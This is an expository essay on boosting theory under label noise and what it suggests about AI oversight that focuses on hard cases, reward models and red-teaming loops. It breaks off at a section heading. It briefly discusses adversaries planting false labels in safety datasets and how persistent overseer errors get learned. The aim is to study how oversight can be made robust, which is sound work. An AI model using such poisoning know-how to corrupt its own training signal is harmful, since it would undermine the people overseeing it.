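# What boosting theory under label noise predicts for oversight that focuses on hard cases

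## Boosting, label noise and hard-case oversight

Boosting is a family of machine-learning methods that combine many rough prediction rules into one accurate rule. They train the rough rules one after another, each time putting more emphasis on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. The best-known boosting method is AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995. It performs well on many problems but can perform badly when some of the training labels are wrong, because mislabeled examples and difficult ones both show up as prediction errors.

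Developers of AI systems concentrate their effort in a similar way, because good judgment is expensive. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) describes scalable oversight as the study of how to train and evaluate AI systems where cost limits accurate feedback. One of its examples is AI-written code that may contain a subtle security hole. An expert needs a long time to judge such code reliably. The overseer (the person, panel or other model that supplies the labels or judgments a model learns from) therefore cannot check everything with equal care. The obvious way to save effort is hard-case oversight, which means devoting more labels, training weight or attention to the cases that the model or the overseer tends to get wrong.

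Focusing oversight on hard cases to save effort might also amplify wrong labels, including labels that someone planted on purpose. Boosting theorists have studied a related mathematical question for decades. Their theorems are about boosting algorithms, so any conclusion about oversight is an inference from them.

### Weak learners and edges

*The Boosting Approach to Machine Learning* (Schapire, 2002) opens with the example of a spam filter. A rule such as "if the message contains 'buy now', predict spam" misses most spam but does better than random guessing, and such rules are far easier to find than one accurate filter. A weak learner is a procedure that returns a rule somewhat better than chance on any weighting of the examples it receives. The rule's edge is the amount by which it beats chance, which for a two-way choice is one half minus its weighted error rate. A rule that errs on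 40 percent of the weighted examples therefore has an edge of 0.1.

The common textbook weak learner returns a decision stump, a rule that tests a single feature. *Weak Learning, Boosting, and the AdaBoost algorithm* gives the example of a lender who refuses a loan whenever the applicant's credit score is below some number. The weak learner tries every feature and every threshold and keeps the best stump.

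Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s whether such a procedure could be made arbitrarily accurate, and Schapire proved in 1989 that it could. His original construction already focused on hard cases. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) describes it as a majority vote of three rules. The first rule was learned from an ordinary sample, the second from a sample in which the first got half the examples wrong, and the third from examples on which the first two disagreed.

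### AdaBoost step by step

AdaBoost starts from a fixed set of m examples, each with a recorded label of plus one or minus one, and gives every example the weight 1/m. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, set out what happens in each round:

1. The weak learner receives the weighted examples and returns a rule h.
2. The algorithm adds up the weights of the examples that h gets wrong. The sum is the weighted error, ε.
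3. The rule h receives a vote, α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
4. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every missed example by e^α and the weight of every other example by e^(−α), then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one.

After the last round, the combined model adds up the rules' votes on a new example and predicts the sign of the total. A rule with an error of 0.10 gets a vote of about 1.10, one with an error of 0.30 gets 0.42, one with an error of 0.45 gets 0.10, and one with an error of 0.50, which is no better than chance, gets 0.

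The vote formula implies that after each round, the examples that the latest rule missed hold exactly half of the total weight. Suppose there are ten examples of equal weight and a rule misses three of them. Then ε is 0.3 and e^α is √(0.7/0.3), about 1.53. Each missed example goes from a weight of 1/10 to 1/6, and each of the other seven drops to 1/14, so each group has a total weight of one half. In general, before normalization, the total weight of the missed examples goes from ε to ε·√((1 − ε)/ε), and that of the others goes from 1 − ε to (1 − ε)·√(ε/(1 − ε)). Both new totals equal √(ε(1 − ε)), so each group holds half of the weight.

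*Notes 15* (Chan, 2021), a set of lecture notes on learning theory, explains the purpose of this reweighting. Under the new weights, the old rule has an error of exactly one half. The weak learner must have an error below one half on any weighting, so it has to return a different rule. This is useful, but the reweighting does not depend on why the old rule missed an example. If a rule misses one example in a thousand, that example holds half the weight in the next round, whether it is a subtle case or a typing error.

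The effect compounds over many rounds. If every rule has a weighted error of 0.3, an example that ten rules in a row misclassify weighs about 4,800 times as much as one that all ten classify correctly. More generally, Kalai and Servedio note in *Boosting in the Presence of Noise* that a wrong label can give an example exponentially more weight in AdaBoost than it would otherwise have.

Freund and Schapire also proved that the share of training examples the combined model gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(ε(1 − ε)). This product is at most exp(−2Σγ²), where γ is the edge in each round. With a thousand examples and an edge of 0.1 in every round, about 350 rounds are enough to leave no training mistakes. The proof doesn't require the labels to be correct. A mistake here means a disagreement with the recorded label, so if a run keeps meeting the theorem's condition until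 no training mistakes remain, the combined model has learned every wrong label in the set along with the right ones.

### Margins and potential functions

A second description of AdaBoost makes it easier to compare with the way people train modern models. Write F(x) for the combined model's score on example x, the sum of the votes. The margin is the label times the score, yF(x). It is positive when the model agrees with the label, negative when the model contradicts it, and large in either direction when the model is confident. (Freund and Schapire divide by the sum of the votes, which keeps the margin between minus one and one. The undivided version is the one that governs the weights.)

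Unrolling the weight updates shows that an example's weight is proportional to exp(−margin), with the margin counted over the rounds so far. AdaBoost minimizes the average of exp(−margin) over the training set step by step, each round adding one rule with the vote that lowers this average the most. Friedman and colleagues show that the half-weight property follows from this. At the best vote, the slope of the average with respect to that vote is zero, which happens only when the weight on missed examples equals the weight on the rest.

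They also show that if F could be any function, the score that minimizes the average would be half the logarithm of the odds of the recorded label. For example, if 90 percent of emails with exactly the same description are labeled "spam", their ideal score is ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. With such an unrestricted F, a minority of wrong labels would lower the model's confidence without changing its prediction. The trouble arises because real boosters can combine only a limited set of rules.

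The function exp(−margin) is a potential function, a penalty that depends on the margin and whose total a booster tries to lower. Long and Servedio (2009) define convex potential functions in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, whose title states their result. Such a function must be convex, never increase as the margin grows, have a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approach zero for large positive margins. An example's weight is the steepness of the potential at its margin. The table compares the weights before rescaling for AdaBoost and two alternatives, the logistic loss of ordinary statistics and a booster named MadaBoost.

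| Margin | AdaBoost | Logistic loss | MadaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (confident contradiction of the label) | 148 | 0.99 | 1 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 (undecided) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 (agreement with the label) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The logistic loss and MadaBoost both cap the weight of a single example before rescaling, but AdaBoost does not. Under every convex potential, the weight never falls as the classifier contradicts the example's label more strongly.

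### How labels go wrong

A wrong label is a recorded label that differs from the judgment the overseer is meant to give. Theorists have several models of how wrong labels arise, and a theorem proved for one model can fail for another.

The mildest kind is random label noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half. An example is a reviewer who misclicks on one item in twenty, regardless of what the item contains. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) classes this noise as benign and notes that many efficient learning algorithms have versions that tolerate it at any rate below one half. Because every label is equally likely to flip, an algorithm can cancel out the noise on average.

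Under bounded noise, also called Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary from case to case but stays below a fixed limit under one half. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise*, give the example of handwriting: a reader is much more likely to mistake a cursive "e" for an "a" than to misread a printed capital. They consider uniform noise unrealistic, citing observations that human annotators' error rates vary. Massart noise is surely the more natural model for oversight too, since a tired reviewer makes more mistakes on a forty-page contract than on a greeting. Each label is still more likely to be right than wrong, so taking the majority of several independent labels reduces errors. With a flip probability of 20 percent, the majority of three independent labels is wrong about 10 percent of the time.

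Relabeling a case does not correct a persistent error, because the error recurs each time. Suppose a panel follows guidelines to reward answers that cite sources, but nobody on the panel checks whether the sources exist. The panel will approve an invented citation every time, so the flip probability on that case is one, which exceeds any limit below one half.

Errors like this belong to the agnostic setting, which *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) describes as making no assumption about how labels arise. The theory then compares the learner with the best rule in some class. If that rule disagrees with 12 percent of the recorded labels, the learner's task is to get close to 12 percent. Because error is measured against the recorded labels, a learner used for oversight can score well by copying the panel's weakness for invented citations. Kalai and Servedio,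 who study random noise, measure error against the true labels instead, so a guarantee about "error" in their setting may not mean the same thing as one in the agnostic setting.

Agnostic noise corrupts labels but leaves the examples alone, as Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009) note. Under malicious noise, an adversary can sometimes replace both the example and its label with anything. A contractor who slips made-up prompts with false labels into a safety dataset is one such adversary. *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) connects this model to boosting.

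Diakonikolas and colleagues stress that a booster for agnostic noise does not give a booster for bounded noise, even though bounded noise is milder. The agnostic booster requires a weak learner that tolerates agnostic noise. For some problems no efficient learner of that kind exists, and the available weak learner may tolerate only bounded noise.

### Four meanings of "hard"

Talk of "hard cases" runs together at least four different things, and wrong labels affect them differently.

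In AdaBoost, a hard example is one with high loss against its recorded label, meaning that the model's prediction disagrees with the label. This measure requires a label, and a wrong label is enough to make a trivial case look hard. Freund and Schapire mention as an advantage of AdaBoost that the examples it weights most heavily are often outliers, either mislabeled or ambiguous. In an experiment on handwritten digits, one of the most heavily weighted images after four rounds was labeled 7, but the combined vote ranked 4 first and 9 second.

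A second measure of hardness is closeness to the decision boundary, where the model's score is near zero or its predicted probability is near one half. In one of their training methods, Mallen and Belrose train a model on cheap, unreliable labels, then obtain high-quality labels for the examples on which it is least certain. They choose these examples without using any high-quality labels. The two measures can rank the same case at opposite ends. When a model confidently contradicts an example's label, AdaBoost gives that example the most weight, but sorting from most to least uncertain puts it last.

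Disagreement among overseers suggests that a case is hard for the people or models judging it, but the model being trained may not find it hard. If five reviewers split three to two over whether a joke is demeaning, that model may still be confident in its answer and have a very small loss against the majority label. A case can also be hard when all the overseers agree, as the panel with the invented citations shows.

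Finally, a case may count as hard because an adversary searched for an input on which the model fails and found one. The inputs found this way depend on who searched, with what tools, for how long, and what they counted as failure. Such cases may be rare or absent in ordinary use. If the searcher also proposes the label, the same person controls both the input and its label, as in malicious noise.

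### Preference pairs, reward models and red-teaming loops

Much of the training that shapes how language models behave uses comparisons. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label for which one an overseer judged better. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score any answer, and developers then train another model to produce answers that score highly. The overseer's judgment reaches that second model only through the scores, so a mistake in the reward model can affect many answers that no overseer reads.

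Training a reward model on preference pairs uses arithmetic close to that of boosting. The natural margin of a pair is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other. The usual training method lowers the average of ln(1 + exp(−margin)), which is again the logistic loss, and each pair's weight in changing the margin is 1/(1 + exp(margin)). Schapire gives the same expression for example weights in a logistic version of AdaBoost. Ordinary training therefore already gives more weight to pairs the reward model ranks wrongly, up to a ceiling of one per pair. A developer who then selects or up-weights hard pairs adds to this focus. Freund, Schapire and two coauthors had already applied boosting to ranking in 1998, when they published an algorithm for combining preferences.

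Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In a red-teaming loop, people or other models attack the current model, an overseer labels what they find, and the developer retrains the model on the results before the next round of attacks. Each round targets the failures that remain after the previous one. Schapire's original boosting construction similarly trained a rule on a sample in which half the examples were ones the previous rule had got wrong.

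### Where the match is loose

In oversight, a boosting example corresponds to a prompt with an answer, or to a preference pair, and its recorded label corresponds to the overseer's judgment. Weight corresponds to whatever the developer divides unequally among examples, whether labels, training weight or reviewers' hours. A boosting round is one pass of selecting, labeling and retraining.

The weak learner's counterpart in oversight is harder to identify. The obvious candidate is the training procedure, which takes weighted examples and returns a rule. But the overseer also needs an edge, because the model can't learn anything from the labels unless the overseer's judgments beat chance on the hard cases. AdaBoost has no counterpart to this requirement, since its labels are supplied from outside before the first round. Showing that the weak learner keeps its edge therefore doesn't show that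 the overseer keeps one, and that claim needs its own evidence.

AdaBoost also differs from most oversight in how it combines rounds of training. It keeps every rule it has trained, with the vote each originally received, and a rule that barely beat chance on a badly skewed weighting gets only a small vote. Developers usually retrain one model, so no small vote limits the effect of a bad round, which can overwrite what the model learned earlier. But a later round of clean labels can undo the damage, whereas AdaBoost can only outvote an old rule. It is not clear in advance which effect is larger, or therefore whether this difference makes boosting theory too pessimistic or too optimistic about oversight.

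AdaBoost also has no step for checking labels. A mislabeled example stays in the training set every round, and its weight grows each time a rule contradicts its label. An overseer can send a suspicious case for a second opinion, so the high loss that would have increased the error's influence in AdaBoost becomes a reason to check the label. Collecting new labels helps average out independent errors but does not remove persistent ones.

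AdaBoost also keeps the set of examples fixed and changes only their weights. A red-teaming loop adds cases that did not exist when training began, some written by people with a motive. Theorems about reweighting a fixed sample do not directly cover this.

Developers select some cases before anyone has labeled them, for example by picking those on which a model is least certain. A wrong label cannot be the reason such a case was chosen. The label it later receives may still be wrong, and more often than average if the chosen cases are also hard for the overseer. But this step lacks the feedback specific to AdaBoost, in which a wrong label raises the weight of its own example. That feedback returns if the developer then trains hardest on the examples whose new labels the model contradicts.

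## The view that focusing on hard cases amplifies wrong labels

AdaBoost's reweighting step gives half of the total weight to the examples that the latest rule missed. A rule that has found the real pattern in the data predicts the correct answer for most mislabeled examples, and these count as misses because the predictions don't match the labels. Mislabeled examples therefore tend to receive this extra weight round after round, while correctly labeled examples stop receiving it as soon as a rule gets them right.

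### How the share of wrong labels grows

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels, and all examples start with equal weight. The first rule misses all 50, along with 150 examples whose labels are correct, so its weighted error is 0.2. After reweighting, the 200 missed examples have half of the total weight. The 50 with wrong labels are a quarter of those, so they have 12.5 percent of the total.

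The second rule again misses the 50 mislabeled examples, plus 30 of the 150 hard examples and 80 of the 800 that the first rule got right. Its error under the new weights is 0.125 + 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.25. The mislabeled examples account for half of this error, so they have 25 percent of the weight in the third round.

| Examples | Number | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
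| Wrong label | 50 | 5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Correct label, missed by the first rule | 150 | 15% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Correct label, not missed by the first rule | 800 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

One mislabeled example now weighs as much as twelve examples that both rules got right. The third rule can therefore lower its weighted error by fitting one wrong label and misclassifying up to eleven easy, correctly labeled examples. The same trade would have raised the first rule's error. The 80 heaviest examples all have the same weight. Boosting is meant to find 30 of them, the hard examples that both rules missed, but the other 50 have wrong labels.

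If wrong labels hold a share s of the weight and a rule with weighted error ε misses all of them, their share in the next round is s/(2ε). The error ε includes the wrong labels, so it is at least s, and the new share is at most one half. It reaches one half when the rule misses only the wrong labels. Another rule that missed every wrong label would then have an error of at least one half, and so no edge over random guessing. To get an edge, the weak learner has to return a rule that fits some of the wrong labels, and the combined model begins to learn them.

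Wrong labels can gain weight quickly even when the rules are weak. If every rule has an edge of 0.1 and disagrees with all the wrong labels, their share of the total weight grows by a quarter each round, from 5 percent to about 47 percent in ten rounds.

The share can also grow when a rule misses only some of the wrong labels. If the rule misses a fraction m of their weight, their share is multiplied by m/(2ε) + (1 − m)/(2(1 − ε)). This factor is above one whenever m is greater than ε, meaning that the rule misses wrong labels at a higher rate than it misses examples overall. In this case the share can pass one half, because the wrong labels that the rule fits also keep some weight. Under random label noise, a rule that is right about most examples meets the condition in the first round unless it has already fitted the noise.

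Errors that follow a pattern behave differently because a model can learn them. A rule that copies a panel's habit of approving invented citations will match most of those wrong labels, so their share of the weight doesn't grow. Applying the arithmetic to oversight is an inference, and there the arithmetic concerns scattered errors that a model would otherwise have ignored.

### Experiments with added label noise

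Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared AdaBoost with two other ways of building an ensemble, bagging and randomization. All three used C4.5 to grow the trees. Bagging trains each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set, so each sample omits some examples and repeats others. Randomization trains every tree on the full training set with all examples weighted equally, but picks each split at random from the 20 best candidates.

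On 33 data sets without added noise, AdaBoost did best. It beat a single tree on 17 of them and never did significantly worse. It did better than bagging on eight and worse on one.

In nine of the data sets, Dietterich then changed a random 5, 10 or 20 percent of the labels to a wrong class. The table shows the number of data sets on which AdaBoost was significantly better, significantly worse, or not clearly different.

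| Labels changed | AdaBoost against a single tree | Against bagging | Against randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 unclear | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 unclear | 6 better, 1 worse, 2 unclear |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 unclear | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 unclear | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 unclear |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 unclear | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 unclear | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 unclear |
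| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 unclear | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 unclear | 0 better, 5 worse, 4 unclear |

Randomization is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of focus, because the randomized trees also trained on every wrong label but gave every example equal weight. With 20 percent noise, they still beat a single tree on five data sets and lost on two, so exposure to wrong labels alone doesn't explain why AdaBoost did so badly.

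Dietterich also tracked the weights on one data set, where 560 of 2,800 training examples had wrong labels. The mislabeled examples' share of the total weight rose quickly from 20 percent to one half, the same ceiling as in the arithmetic above. The average mislabeled example then weighed four times as much as the average correctly labeled one. Many of AdaBoost's individual trees had error rates near 45 percent, close to guessing, although part of that error came from noise in the test labels.

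Dietterich chose the nine data sets because at least two of the methods had already differed on them, and the statistical test behind the counts is known to find differences somewhat too often, so the direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size. Opitz and Maclin (1999), in *Popular Ensemble Methods*, compared bagging and boosting on 23 data sets and also found bagging more resilient to noise.

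In *Boosting in the presence of label noise*, Bootkrajang and Kabán (2013) used a form of logistic regression that estimates how often labels flip, and allows for it, as AdaBoost's weak learner. They corrupted 10 or 30 percent of the training labels in seven data sets and tested on clean labels. The committee of noise-aware classifiers made fewer errors than a committee of ordinary ones on four of the seven, but it was still susceptible to label noise because AdaBoost kept directing the classifiers toward difficult examples, which were likely to include the mislabeled ones. This result comes from small classifiers, but if it carries over to oversight, a more careful training procedure may not make up for a selection method that keeps supplying wrong labels.

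### A theorem about every convex potential

The usual explanation for these failures was that AdaBoost's weights grow exponentially without limit. If so, a potential function that grows more slowly should help, and the designers of some later boosters had this in mind. MadaBoost and LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, both have such a function. But Long and Servedio proved that no convex potential function makes a booster of this type tolerate random label noise.

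Their theorem applies to any convex potential and any noise rate above zero and below one half. For each such combination, there is a set of four examples that some weighted vote of two base rules classifies correctly. A booster finds such a vote when there is no noise, but with noise, the vote that minimizes the potential gets two of the four examples wrong, which is no better than random guessing.

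The examples depend on the chosen potential and noise rate, so the theorem shows that failure is possible but does not estimate how often it occurs in practice. The booster fails even with the mildest kind of noise and even when it trains on the exact noisy distribution, as though it had unlimited data. Collecting more data of the same kind would therefore not help.

Stopping early doesn't help either. Long and Servedio rotate the four points so that the first base rule the booster picks takes it to the bad minimum after one round, and it stays there in every later round.

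### The four examples, worked through

Each example is a point in the plane, and the two base rules simply return its two coordinates. The combined score is α₁ times the first coordinate plus α₂ times the second, where α₁ and α₂ are the votes. Every true label is plus one, so a positive score is correct. There are three distinct points, and one of them appears twice:

- The large-margin point is at (1, 0).
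- The puller is at (γ, 5γ).
- The penalizer is at (γ, −γ), and it appears twice.

Here γ is a small positive number. The first rule alone classifies all four examples correctly, but the puller and the penalizers only by a small margin. The table shows what happens under AdaBoost's exponential loss when γ is 0.05 and 10 percent of labels flip. The loss is smallest at votes of about 1.27 and 2.01.

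| Example | Position | Best score using the first rule alone | Score at the minimum with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin point | (1, 0) | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Puller | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.06 | −0.04 |

With clean labels, the booster could keep raising α₁. At α₁ = 20, the puller and the penalizers would each have a score of 1, and the loss would be low on every example. With noisy labels, a tenth of the copies of the large-margin point are labeled −1, and at α₁ = 20 each of those copies would have a loss of e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the booster has to keep α₁ small. If the large-margin point were the only example, the best value of α₁ would be ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. The other examples raise it to 1.27.

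With α₁ at 1.27, the first rule gives the puller and the penalizers a score of only 0.06. Their loss would fall considerably if their scores moved closer to 1.10. Each unit of α₂ raises the puller's score by 0.25 and lowers each penalizer's score by 0.05. Near the starting point, the puller's loss falls two and a half times as fast as the combined loss of the two penalizers rises, so the booster raises α₂. The benefit shrinks as the puller's score improves, and the two effects balance when α₂ is about 2.01. By then the second rule has lowered each penalizer's score by 0.10, from 0.06 to below zero.

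The average loss at this minimum is 0.839. Every vote that classifies all four examples correctly has an average loss of at least 0.842, so minimizing the potential gives a wrong answer, though the difference in loss is very small. Wrong labels make up 10 percent of the data but 22 percent of the weight at the minimum. The mislabeled copies of the large-margin point make up only 2.5 percent of the data but 11 percent of the weight.

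The mislabeled copies of the large-margin point cause the failure. If only that point has noisy labels, the booster still misclassifies the penalizers, giving them a score of about −0.09. If its labels are clean and the other three examples keep their noise, the booster classifies all four correctly. The failure also depends on the size of γ. With exponential loss and 10 percent noise, it occurs whenever γ is below about 0.074 and disappears above that value.

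In this example, wrong labels on the easiest case cause errors on cases the model could otherwise only just get right. Applying this to oversight is an inference, but it could matter for how overseers choose what to check. Overseers who review the most uncertain cases would probably miss these labels, while those who review the highest-loss cases would find them first.

A weight cap changes the numbers but does not remove the problem. For the large-margin point alone, MadaBoost's best α₁ is ln 9, about 2.2, which is still far below the 20 or so that the small-margin points need. Under any convex potential, the penalty for contradicting a label keeps growing at least in proportion to the score, so raising the score of an easy example always increases the penalty from its mislabeled copies.

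The proof uses base rules that return fractions, and most boosters use rules that answer yes or no. Long and Servedio therefore ran a test with 21 yes-or-no features. They generated 100 data sets of 4,000 examples each, with 1,000 large-margin examples, 1,000 pullers and 2,000 penalizers:

- In a large-margin example, all 21 features agree with the true label.
- In a puller, the first 11 features agree with the label and the other 10 disagree.
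- In a penalizer, 5 of the first 11 features agree and 6 of the last 10 do.

A majority vote of all 21 features gets every true label right. A booster can go wrong by favoring the first 11 features, because a vote of those alone does well on the large-margin examples and the pullers but gets every penalizer wrong. Long and Servedio flipped 10 percent of the labels and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost, whereas the majority vote would disagree with only about 10 percent of the recorded labels. Capping the weights, as LogitBoost and MadaBoost do, removed at most about a quarter of AdaBoost's error above that 10 percent.

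### What happens without the focus

If extra weight on mistakes is the problem, the obvious remedy is to remove it. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) examines the "unhinged" loss, 1 − margin, which does this. Its slope is constant, so every example keeps the same weight however badly the model does on it. Other researchers had proposed this loss because random label noise does not change which model minimizes it.

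Minimizing this loss over votes of limited size points the model in the direction of the average of each example's label times its position. Flipping 10 percent of labels at random multiplies that average by 0.8 but doesn't change its direction, so the predictions stay the same.

But those predictions can be bad even when every label is correct. Long and Servedio give an example in which half of the data sits at one point near the boundary and the other half is split between two clear-cut points. A weighted vote can classify every point correctly, but the clear-cut points dominate the average, so the model misclassifies the half near the boundary. With a margin parameter of 0.05, that half receives a score of about −0.006. The model is 50 percent accurate with or without label noise.

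If the weights stay constant, the weak learner can return the same rule every round. Long and Servedio conclude that giving more weight to misclassified examples is key to AdaBoost's ability to boost. They also note that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so this failure is also a worst case.

Their earlier theorem includes a similar result about limiting the total size of the votes, a common way to restrain a booster. For any limit fixed in advance, they construct noisy data on which the booster misclassifies nearly half the examples. When votes are small and the base rules give only faint signals, all scores stay close to zero. Over that narrow range the potential is almost a straight line, so the booster gains almost as much from improving an answer that is already right as from correcting a wrong one.

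These results weaken any simple argument against focusing oversight on hard cases. A developer who spreads effort evenly may avoid amplifying random errors but still leave the hard cases wrong. This too is an inference, but it suggests that the useful question is how much to focus on hard cases and under what conditions.

### The reply: the type of model is at fault

Long and Servedio acknowledge that some kinds of boosting can tolerate noise. Kalai and Servedio had already built a booster whose error gets close to the noise rate, and had shown that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient general-purpose booster can do better. Their booster produces a branching program, a flowchart whose paths can split and rejoin, whereas AdaBoost produces a weighted vote. Long and Servedio point out that a later branching-program booster gets all four of their examples right when the noise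 rate is below one quarter.

Later papers mostly omit this qualification. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the model class (weighted votes over fixed rules) rather than the convex loss or the boosting algorithm. An earlier version, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), lists dozens of papers that cite the theorem, almost all of which attribute the failure to the loss or the algorithm and don't mention the model class.

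Their argument starts from a puzzle about proper losses. A loss is proper if a forecaster minimizes it by reporting the true probability, as with the logistic and squared losses. When 10 percent of labels flip, each of the four examples is recorded as positive 90 percent of the time. Reporting 90 percent for every example would minimize a proper loss and classify all four correctly. Yet minimizing the same loss over weighted votes misclassifies half of them.

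The worked example shows where the difference comes from. Under exponential loss, the ideal score is 1.10 for every point, which would bring the average loss down to 0.6. The large-margin point reaches that score when α₁ is 1.10, but the puller and the penalizers all reach it only when α₁ is about 22 and α₂ is zero. No pair of votes does both, and the lowest average loss any pair achieves is 0.839. Long and Servedio gave a similar explanation. On their data, boosting must produce either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses, whereas a model that could give every example the same low confidence could keep the loss from every error small.

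Mansour and colleagues then find that weighted votes still fail with asymmetric losses, which treat the two kinds of error differently. With enough noise and asymmetry, the best weighted vote gets three of the four examples wrong.

Next they keep the convex losses and the usual boosting recipe but change the model. Their algorithm, ModaBoost, chooses a region of the input space in each round and adjusts the score only there. If the region is always the whole space, ModaBoost builds an ordinary weighted vote and fails on the four examples. With other choices it builds several other types of model:

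- For a decision tree, the region is one leaf, which the algorithm splits further.
- An alternating decision tree can attach several splits at the same place and add up their scores.
- For a nearest-neighbor classifier, the region consists of the examples that have a particular training example among their nearest neighbors.
- For a branching program, the region can combine several leaves.

All four of these succeed on Long and Servedio's data at any noise rate below one half when the loss is symmetric. The reason is easiest to see in a decision tree, where each leaf predicts the more common label among its examples. If a fraction p of those examples are truly positive and labels flip with probability η, the fraction labeled positive is η + (1 − 2η)p. With 10 percent noise, a leaf that is 70 percent positive appears to be 66 percent positive, so its prediction does not change.

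Mansour and colleagues ran experiments on the same data with four losses and several noise rates, and the results matched the theory. Decision trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers always reached the best possible prediction, while weighted votes fell to 50 percent accuracy when γ was small.

Decision trees and branching programs are more flexible than a weighted vote, but they can take longer to train. The number of rounds that ModaBoost's guarantee requires for a decision tree is exponential in the number it requires for a weighted vote. For a branching program, it is only polynomial in that number. These are worst-case bounds, and a tree needs only one round on the four-example data.

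### How far the reply reaches

The reply refutes the claim that noise makes all convex boosters fail. It is less clear how much this should reassure someone with a real, noisy data set.

The four examples are an easy test for a tree because all the true labels are positive. A constant prediction is therefore correct, and a tree makes one before its first split. The weighted vote would also succeed if it had a third base rule that always predicted "positive". The argument about majorities in leaves is more general and provides most of the support for the conclusion.

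That argument requires each leaf to have enough labels for the correct one to be the majority. Mansour and colleagues assume that training covers the whole domain, and they set aside how well the model does on new examples. Every point in their data appears many times, with more correct labels than wrong ones, but in most real data sets an unusual example appears once. If a tree keeps splitting until that example has a leaf to itself, its single label decides the prediction, even if that label is wrong.

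Dietterich's experiments used decision trees as the base rules, so the committees were far more flexible than a vote over two coordinates, and AdaBoost still did badly once labels were noisy. A plausible reading is that wrong labels can hurt in two ways. A model that is too rigid misclassifies some correctly labeled examples to reduce its loss on the mislabeled ones, as in Long and Servedio's example, while a flexible model can fit the wrong labels. Extra weight on missed examples pushes the model toward both failures.

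Bartlett and Traskin (2007), in *AdaBoost is Consistent*, show that AdaBoost avoids both problems if training stops early enough. They prove that its error then approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve as the number of training examples, n, grows. Stopping after nᵃ rounds is early enough, where a is a fixed power between 0 and 1. With 10,000 examples and a = 0.9, that is about 4,000 rounds, though the theorem concerns the limit and does not establish how accurate the classifier is at that size.

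The result requires that weighted votes of the base rules can bring the loss arbitrarily close to the lowest value any function could reach. Decision trees with one more leaf than there are features meet this condition, as do rules that divide the space with a plane. The result also requires that the individual rules cannot fit every possible labeling of arbitrarily large sets of points.

In their first paper on the theorem, Long and Servedio explain that their data do not contradict this result, because two fixed coordinates fail the flexibility condition. The gap between 0.839 and 0.6 in the worked example measures that failure. Bartlett and Traskin also cite cases in which AdaBoost does not reach the lowest possible error when it runs without a limit on rounds, so the limit matters even for a flexible model.

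This theorem, like those for the agnostic setting, measures error against the recorded labels, so it would also guarantee that the model learns an overseer's persistent errors.

### What each side implies for a large network

None of these theorems is about neural networks, so their implications for large ones are inferences. The closest match to Long and Servedio's setting is a network whose internal features stay fixed while the developer trains only a final linear layer. A reward model built this way computes a weighted sum of fixed features, and the weights are usually learned with the logistic loss, which is a convex potential. Their theorem suggests that wrong labels on obvious pairs, such as a good answer against gibberish, could keep the weights small, and that the model could then get some subtle pairs right only by getting others wrong. More labels with the same error rate would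 not necessarily fix this. A real network has thousands of features, while the theorem's example has two, so it has much more room to fit every case, but whether it has enough has to be measured.

The reply becomes more relevant if the developer trains the whole network, because the network can then change its features and doesn't have to make different kinds of cases share two votes. On Mansour and colleagues' account, a convex loss and a focus on mistakes should then do no harm under random label noise, provided each kind of case has enough labels for the correct answer to be the most common.

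Oversight that focuses on hard cases may not meet this requirement. A search for unusual failures tends to produce prompts with few close neighbors in the training data, and a developer may buy only one label for each, which leaves no majority to learn from. A large network can lower its training loss by memorizing the wrong labels along with the right ones, and putting extra weight on the cases it still gets wrong speeds up the memorization. Bartlett and Traskin's condition also suggests that many passes over a fixed pool of hard cases are riskier than the same number of passes over a growing pool.

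The two sides therefore expect different results from larger models. If rigidity causes most of the harm, training on noisy hard cases should hurt a larger network less. If memorization causes most of it, a larger network could do worse unless the developer stops training early, collects several labels per case or limits the weight of any one example. Mansour and colleagues leave open whether similar breakdowns exist for other practical combinations of loss, algorithm and model, and call for boosting algorithms that work with overparameterized models. Tests that vary the size of a reward model and the difficulty of its preference pairs provide more direct evidence on this disagreement than a theorem about four points.

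## The view that focusing is safe when no case can dominate

A wrong label does limited harm to a booster if the label can never gain much weight. Several noise-tolerant boosters therefore still concentrate on mistakes but limit the effect that a single label can have on the final model. This limit has drawbacks, usually lower accuracy on rare cases or longer training.

### Weight caps

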